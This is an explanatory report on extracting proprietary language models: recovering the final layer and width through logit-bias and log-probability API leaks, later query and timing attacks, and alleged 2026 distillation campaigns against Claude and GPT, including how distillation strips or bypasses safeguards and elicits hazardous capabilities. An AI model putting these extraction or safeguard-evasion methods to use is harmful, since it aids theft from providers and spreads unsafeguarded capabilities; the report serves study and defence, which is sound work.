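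The attacker can also recover W from the same outputs, but not uniquely. Writing the first two outputs of the small model as columns gives a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This equals WG, where G is the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). A model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹h as its hidden vector would give exactly the same logits, since WG·G⁻¹h = Wh. For the third prompt, the original model's hidden vector is (0, 1) and this model's would be (0.6, −0.2), the mixture found earlier. The same is true for any other invertible G, so the attacker can't identify the true W from the outputs alone. The SVD version of the attack has the same ambiguity but is more accurate, because it uses more outputs than the minimum.

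For LLaMA 7B, W contains 131 million numbers and G about 17 million, so most of the layer's structure is recoverable. In principle an attacker can recover more, because transformers normalise the hidden vector before the last layer, which fixes its length. G must therefore preserve length, as a rotation does, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. Carlini and colleagues proved this but had no efficient algorithm for it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives a method based on the same fact. Normalised vectors lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid, so fitting an ellipsoid to the outputs reveals the stretching.

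### How the API gave the logits away

The team knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. A setting called logit bias also let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens they chose. Developers used it to ban words or to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers. Combining these two features, each fairly harmless by itself, exposed the logits.

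A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. This logarithm is the same for every token in a given answer, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The bias made this difference measurable for unlikely tokens, which would otherwise not appear in the top five.

In the small model's first output, (1, 2, 3, 0), the third token has the highest logit. If a user adds a bias of 10 to the fourth token's logit, the logits become (1, 2, 3, 10), and the API reports log-probabilities of about −7.001 for the third token and −0.001 for the fourth. The fourth token is ahead by 7 with the bias of 10, so its original logit was 3 lower than the third token's.

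When each answer includes five log-probabilities, one token serves as the reference and the attacker learns four logits per query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attack needs more prompts than the model's width. Measuring only the width takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs logits for slightly more tokens than the width rather than for the whole vocabulary. In either case, as with the softmax models in the previous section, the attacker learns only differences between logits, here relative to the reference token, not their absolute level.

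An attacker can use the logit bias to recover logits even without log-probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias at which this happens equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. The same kind of threshold search recovers a logistic regression from labels alone. The team's best version took 3.7 queries per logit and was accurate to 18 bits, compared with a quarter of a query and 23 bits with log-probabilities.

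### What the team recovered

OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Error in the last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
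| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, and the team deleted all the data from the attack. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the recovered and true weights under the best-fitting G. For comparison, randomly initialised weights had an error of about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

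This result is easy to overestimate. According to their results table, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, two small models that OpenAI has since retired, although they write in the text that the extraction worked for all five models. They did not extract the layer from the other three because they wanted to protect the weights. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo is the estimate for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) repeats the $2,000 as the price of GPT-4's last layer, but Carlini and colleagues gave no estimate for that model.

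### Disclosure and the changes to the APIs

A companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that the team had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised that it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They had a working attack in November, and in December they notified the affected providers, including Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days. OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024, and the team published later that month. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

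OpenAI kept both logit bias and log-probabilities but separated them. A user on its developer forum, in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, noticed that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the reported log-probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user dated the change to about 4 March and added that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. The longer list gave attackers little, because they could no longer choose which tokens appeared on it.

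The separation didn't rule out the attack, since the threshold search needs only the bias, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that it made the attack about ten times as expensive. Blocking the attack completely would have meant removing the bias or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and some customers relied on the fuller version.

### A second team and a different view of the leak

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, independently found the same weakness. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, calls the set of outputs a model can produce its image, which is the plane in the small example above. They studied gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, shortly before OpenAI changed the API.

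Finlayson and colleagues' measurements were noisier. OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to identical queries, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They had to work out which copy had answered each time, which they estimated raised the number of queries for one complete output from 25,000 to 133,000. After nearly 6,000 outputs, the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit on the model's width and guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measurement. About 500 faulty outputs would account for the difference.

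That guess is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Many models have widths that are not powers of two, including babbage-002, whose width OpenAI confirmed as 1,536, and two LLaMA models with widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the raw measurement with no faulty outputs. Unlike Carlini and colleagues, the Southern California team report no confirmation from OpenAI, so their result deserves less confidence.

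The teams also disagreed about whether providers should fix the leak. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and worked with the providers to close it. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature, arguing that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build a better model but gives customers a way to check what they are paying for.

They also doubted that making the attack expensive would be enough. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that finding the image would cost about $16,000 without log-probabilities, compared with about $500 with them. But this has to be paid only once. Anyone who has the image can calculate a complete output from a small part of it, as with the third output above. They estimated that this would reduce the queries needed per output for such a model from 25,000 to 800. If the first attacker published the image, everyone else could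 use it without paying to find it.

### What one layer reveals

The width is the most reliable piece of information, and it gives a rough idea of the model's size, but it doesn't reveal the number of layers. In a model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the number of weights in each layer is about 13 times the square of the width, or 218 million for a width of 4,096. Such a model would have 7 billion parameters with 32 layers and 10.5 billion with 48, not counting the vocabulary matrices.

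Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few at a time. A provider can also falsify the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise too weak to noticeably affect the model's answers.

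The recovered layer can also reveal changes that a provider hasn't announced. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the layer's image stays the same, the provider has probably left the last layer alone and either changed a hidden prompt or retrained only other parts of the network. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. A partial change in the image may mean the provider used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to the existing weights, although Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for this to future work.

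They tested the idea on Pythia 70M, a small open model with published copies from many points in its training. An output from one copy fitted only that copy's image, even when compared with the copies saved just before and after it. The image can therefore also help identify which model an API is serving. However, the evidence comes from open models, and the team didn't catch a commercial provider making an unannounced change.

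OpenAI's fix also stopped honest customers from running this check. A model with a width of 4,096 can match almost any 20 log-probabilities with some hidden vector, so a list of the top 20 can't show whether an output belongs to a particular image. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that the top 20 still retain information about the model's input that the user didn't ask about.

An attacker with the last layer can also work backwards from a complete output to the hidden vector. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that log-probabilities determine this vector up to a linear transformation, and uses it as a compact representation to reconstruct hidden prompts. *Pandora's White-Box* simulates a membership inference attack in which the attacker has only the stolen layer. Both attacks are reasons to care about the layer, but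 neither brings the attacker closer to a working copy of the model.

The last layer makes up a small share of the parameters, about 2% in LLaMA 7B, and is useless without the layers that produce the hidden vector. The attack can't continue to the next layer down because it requires the outputs to be a linear function of a shorter vector. A single non-linear step breaks that relationship, and every transformer layer contains several. Carlini and colleagues recovered no capability, so Zhao and colleagues are wrong to cite the attack in their 2025 survey as evidence that outsiders can copy the capabilities of commercial models. The result fits better with their judgement, in the same survey, that complete recovery remains impractical for models with billions of parameters.

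### The APIs of 2025 and 2026

The OpenAI models in these experiments are now several generations old, but the mathematics still applies. According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the standard softmax layer is still the most popular choice for modern transformers, so their outputs have the same low-dimensional structure. The interfaces, however, have changed. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer let users bias the logits. The claim about logit bias is too sweeping, because OpenAI's help pages still documented a bias setting from −100 to 100 in July 2026.

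The 2024 attacks recovered logits only relative to a reference token, which is the most that exact arithmetic allows. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that where an API still accepts a logit bias, rounding can let an attacker recover absolute logits from the identities of the returned tokens. The gaps between the numbers a computer can store double at every power of two, so the rounding when the server adds a bias to a logit depends on the logit's absolute size. With well-chosen biases, this rounding can change which token has the highest logit. In the paper's setting, at most 52 queries recover the absolute logits of two tokens. Once the relative values are known, these two determine the absolute logits of all the others.

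Chen and Gong tested the method on three widely used open-source programs for running language models, and it succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each. In a separate experiment, they used only the tokens a small model chose to recover its complete last layer, up to the usual unknown invertible transformation. The model had a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. The attack assumes that the server adds the bias in 32-bit arithmetic, always picks the top token and computes the same logits every time. OpenAI's API did not meet the last condition in 2024. A simple remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias.

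Ellis and colleagues addressed the harder case, in which users can't set a bias and see one log-probability per answer. Their attack, NightVision, sends each prompt many times, with the model set to choose tokens more randomly, and records the log-probability of whichever token comes up. The prompts are strings of unusual characters, so no next token is especially likely and many different ones appear. The attack then keeps the tokens that appeared for nearly all the prompts, arranges their log-probabilities in a matrix and estimates the model's width from the matrix's singular values, much as in 2024.

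NightVision estimates the number of layers by measuring how long the model takes to respond to long prompts. The attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so the response time for these prompts grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. The attacker finds the constant of proportionality by timing open models, and can then solve for the number of layers. The width and the number of layers together give an estimate of the total number of parameters.

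Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For the larger models, estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average, even when the attacker knew the true width. Timing is also fragile, because models in the Qwen 3.5 family needed a different constant from the rest, and a commercial provider's hardware and software would add uncertainties that the experiments didn't cover.

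Cost is a greater obstacle. NightVision typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack would have needed. At $1 per million tokens, estimating a model's width would cost $400,000, whereas finding the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200 in 2024. Neither Ellis and colleagues nor Chen and Gong attacked a commercial service, so ada and babbage appear to be the only commercial language models from which outsiders have recovered a whole layer through the API, with the owner confirming the result.

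## Copying abilities by training on answers: the campaigns against Claude and GPT

An attacker who wants a language model's abilities rather than its weights can distil the model by training another one on the answers it gives its customers. In 2026, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of GPT) and three US government agencies accused Chinese developers of covertly distilling American models on an enormous scale. It is fairly clear that somebody collected a very large number of answers, but much less clear how much ability the collectors gained from them.

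### From answers to a copy

The attacker first chooses inputs that exercise the ability they want to copy, such as programming problems or legal questions. They send each input to the target model and store the answer. They usually discard some answers, such as programs that fail their tests, so that the copy can learn from answers that are better than the target's average. Then they take a student model, nearly always one already trained on a large body of text, and adjust its parameters until its answers resemble the ones they kept.

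A loss function measures how far the student still has to go. If the API returns the target's probabilities q₁, …, q_K for all K possible answers, and the student's probabilities are p₁, …, p_K, the loss for one input is

L = −(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + … + q_K ln p_K)

This is the cross-entropy, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target's. If the API returns only a text of m tokens, y₁, …, y_m, the attacker can't see the q's and uses

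L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_m | x, y₁, …, y_{m−1})]

Each term is large when the student considered the token that the target wrote unlikely.

Suppose the target gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the full probabilities, the loss is 0.887, and it can't fall below 0.802, its value when the two models agree. Training pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target's probability minus the student's, which is +0.2 for the first word and −0.1 for each of the others. With text alone, the attacker sees only one word. If it is the first, the pushes are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, which are in the right direction but too strong. One time in ten it is the third, and the pushes are −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, which are mostly in the wrong direction. Over many answers, the pushes average out at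 +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the same as with full probabilities, but the noise means the attacker needs more queries. The student can split text into its own tokens, whereas matching probabilities token by token requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

An attacker can also use the target model to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and is trained to favour those that score well. A student trained this way isn't trained on Claude's own answers, so this is distillation only in a loose sense, but Anthropic counts it as a distillation attack.

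### What the attacker saves

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that an attacker could copy an image classifier without seeing its training data or knowing its architecture or what its labels meant. The researchers sent the classifier photographs from large public collections and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. The copies performed well even when their architecture differed from the target's, and the team made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

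Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) objected in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that results like this depend on the attacker already having suitable data. They found that access to inputs resembling the target's training data mattered more than any other factor, including how the attacker chose the queries. A public collection with dozens of kinds of bird in it, for example, overlaps with what a bird classifier was trained on. An attacker with good data saves only the cost of labelling it, while one without good data gets a poor copy. Either way, the attacker still has to pay to collect data, and avoiding that cost is supposed to be a main reason for stealing a model.

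The objection is weaker for language models, because anyone can write a question and a capable model can write thousands more. Anthropic reported in February that some campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, so the target model was supplying the inputs as well as the answers. Answers are harder to produce, since one may be a long proof or a working program that would take an expert hours to write. The objection still applies to the student model, which has to be strong before distillation starts, so someone has to pay to train it first.

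### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Google complained of a campaign that had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised means, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reported. On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the three companies had reached it through services that resell access.

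The White House repeated the accusation in April, ASIS International reported. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in a memo that China was running a deliberate campaign through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese developers. The counts below are Anthropic's. Each daily average is a count from the September report divided by the number of days in its period, with May to July taken as 92 days.

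| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
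| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | | |

The totals cover such different periods that they are a poor guide to who was most active. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gave no September count for SenseTime or MiniMax because it described a different kind of activity for them. SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax had set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

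The same month, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named five of the developers on Anthropic's list, plus StepFun, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

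OpenAI published its own case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. On 24 and 25 July, it had observed 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted an extraction pattern. It then found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had shut down by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Like much of the traffic Anthropic reported, these requests were meant to extract the hidden reasoning a model writes before its answer. That reasoning is valuable because a model trained on worked solutions learns more than one trained on results alone.

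### How good the evidence is

Almost all of this evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic competes with the developers it names, and it supports US export controls on advanced chips, which it believes distillation undermines. These interests are no reason to think it invented the traffic, and a provider can see that traffic better than anyone else can. But outsiders can't check its counts without the logs.

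Anthropic did give specific grounds for its attributions in February, citing matching IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a coordinated switch that ordinary customers would be unlikely to make.

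Attributing individual exchanges is harder. In September, Anthropic reported that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same reselling networks serve many clients. Anthropic's count for any one developer therefore depends on how well it separated the traffic within shared accounts, and it did not explain its method.

The 151 million exchanges shouldn't be read as 151 million training examples, because some had other uses. Anthropic's totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek appear to include requests from the companies' own customers, which the companies secretly used Claude to answer, though Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to build research infrastructure. All of these uses may have helped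 the companies, and may have broken Anthropic's rules.

OpenAI's figures are much smaller and less informative. The busiest two days produced four requests per user, and the total was about a thousandth of what Anthropic had reported in February. OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, and gave no success rate. It attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators were connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no technical evidence for the attribution. When he asked for more, it declined for security reasons.

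#### The dates in the advisory

The dates in the NSA, CISA and FBI account of DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At most three of the listed models existed by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini. The rest, including Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025) and GPT-5 (released that August), came out too late to contribute to the original R1. The agencies seem to mean that version, since they describe R1 as released in early 2025.

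On a charitable reading, the agencies also had later revisions in mind. DeepSeek kept the names but updated the models, releasing a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 on 28 May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have helped to train the May version of R1. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before that version, so its answers are more likely to have been used to train V3.1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out about two weeks before V3.1, which is hardly enough time to collect answers and train on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, the same day as an experimental V3.2, so it could have contributed only to the final V3.2. Even on this reading, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 fall outside the period the agencies give, because none of them had been released by mid-2025.

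Most likely, somebody merged a list of models DeepSeek had queried at various times with a claim about two famous releases. If so, DeepSeek may well have distilled all twelve, but the list isn't evidence about how it made the original R1. That matters because R1 convinced many people that a Chinese developer could match American ones cheaply. The relevant suspicion about R1 concerns OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's researchers addressed it when *Nature* published their R1 paper in September 2025. They denied having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI. They wrote that they had not deliberately included synthetic data in the base model's training data, but that some of the web pages in it contained answers by OpenAI's models.

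The agencies make smaller slips of the same kind. They list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly distilled, but OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a licence that permits almost any use. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. But DeepSeek explained in its V3 report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

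#### Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Suspicion began almost at once, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (in Russian). A screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude circulated online, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis showing that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained a good deal of Claude's output. The analysis doesn't show how the output got there, since Moonshot could have bought it or gathered it from the web, or measure what K3 learned from it.

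Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) found researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and some who credited K3's technical innovations.

The September reports addressed part of this criticism by giving volumes and methods of access, but their accounts of which model Moonshot used don't fit together well. Kratsios named Fable as the source, and the agencies allege that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic, which owns Fable, wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of that class. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic reported that most of the requests Moonshot relayed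 went to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. Even so, Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, five weeks before K3 appeared, so answers from Fable could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

#### The replies from China, and what Chinese documents show

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September, arguing that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Chinese officials had been milder in private when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised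 nothing concrete.

That exchange came to light in November through a Reuters investigation, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This is better evidence than the accusers' counts in one respect, because the people doing the distilling wrote much of it. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's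 plans for coordinating AI agents to train a smaller model to produce such plans.

The documents show that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers saw no need to hide it. They don't confirm the covert campaigns, which involved other models, false accounts and far greater volumes. They also contain no instruction from Beijing to distil American models, though official policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

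### How much ability transfers

For some time, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was the standard reason to think distillation achieved little. The team trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly answers by ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the training closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style, which the raters mistook for competence. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data.

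Experiments since 2025 have given very different results, mainly because the students are stronger and the answers include worked reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek found that a smaller model learned better from a strong teacher, their own R1 model, than by trial and error. They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought one to 47.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Training on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help brought the other to 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%.

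Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They collected worked solutions to 1,000 questions from a Gemini model that showed its reasoning, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them for 26 minutes using 16 graphics chips. The Qwen model had answered 8 of the 30 AIME questions correctly before training. Afterward it answered 15, or 17 with a technique that made it reason for longer, compared with 18 for the Gemini model.

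A thousand solutions are too few to teach a model mathematics. The student had learned most of it in earlier training, and the solutions seem to have taught it to work at length, check its work and try again. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. Students trained on long solutions that ended in wrong answers were only 3.2% less accurate than students trained on correct ones, whereas shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy much more. This explanation also reconciles the new results with those of 2023. Distillation is good at bringing out and organising what a student has already partly learned, but there is little reason to expect a thousand mathematics problems to improve its knowledge of history.

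A more capable model isn't always a better teacher, either. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, a mid-sized Qwen model, than from DeepSeek's R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the same tests. Buying answers from the most capable model may therefore be less useful than that model's ranking suggests.

By these standards, the campaigns collected more than enough data. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. Even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, the smallest of its counts, are 150 times the number of examples used to train s1. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it has published no figures with the claim.

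These comparisons have a serious gap, because every student in the experiments was much weaker than its teacher. K3, according to The Insider, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. A student can overtake its teacher by learning only from the teacher's successes and then practising with reinforcement learning, so K3's scores don't rule out copying, but simple imitation of Opus can't fully explain them. To find out how much Claude's answers contributed, Moonshot would have to train K3 again without them, and no one else could run that test.

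People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The experiments strongly suggest that distillation contributed, but they don't show that it was the main reason, because nobody has measured the other factors.

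### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic argued in February that distilled models were unlikely to retain the safeguards of the originals, and by September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. OpenAI has made a similar argument. This is obviously true of one kind of safeguard, the separate filters that providers run on their servers to block dangerous requests and answers, because a copy running elsewhere doesn't have them.

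A student model can also learn the target's habit of refusing, because refusals are answers too. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, since they also learned to decline as ChatGPT did. This depends on the attacker asking questions that prompt refusals and keeping the results, and someone collecting programming solutions has no reason to do either. Students don't seem to absorb a teacher's caution from unrelated material, at least when the two models have different origins. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher's traits can pass to a student through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, but they saw this only when both models started from the same or closely matched base models, which Claude and Qwen did not.

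A model trained on another model's answers can pick up harmful abilities more easily than caution. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a protected model's answers to harmless questions in fields close to a dangerous one. In tests on hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Anthropic reports that distilled models in its own research also gained ability in biology and cyber operations, even when the collected answers contained little about either. Better general reasoning would explain both findings. A filter that examines one request at a time can't prevent this, because each request is harmless.

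Measurements of the accused companies' models are consistent with the concern but don't show that distillation is the cause. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, the May version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The difference could also come from DeepSeek putting less effort into safety training. A developer can train a distilled model to refuse such requests, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusals away.

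### Breach of contract, fraud and theft

American officials generally call these campaigns theft, while Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Both can be right because the legality depends on how someone obtained the answers and what they had agreed to. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) blurs the distinction between the technique and how the answers are obtained by defining distillation as something a company does with false accounts.

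The simplest claim is breach of contract, against anyone who accepted a provider's terms and then violated them. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. But these terms bind only those who accepted them, not a company like SenseTime that buys transcripts from a vendor. Even if they did apply, suing a company in China for damages would be difficult.

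Much of the conduct Anthropic describes is unlawful for reasons unrelated to distillation. The company reports that the reselling networks opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards and used other companies' API keys.

It is harder to establish that the abilities themselves were stolen. Copyright offers little help, because US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in an answer to the customer. The providers are also in an awkward position on copying, because both have defended lawsuits over training their models on other people's writing. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, noted that questions about who owns the data in AI systems are fraught.

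Trade-secret law is more promising for providers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means. Under the Act, reverse engineering is not improper, which favours the distiller, but misrepresentation is, which favours the provider when the distiller used false identities. The provider would still have to show that a model's abilities count as a secret when it sells the model's answers to the public. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) is a partial precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. No US court appears to have decided whether the same reasoning applies to a language model's answers.

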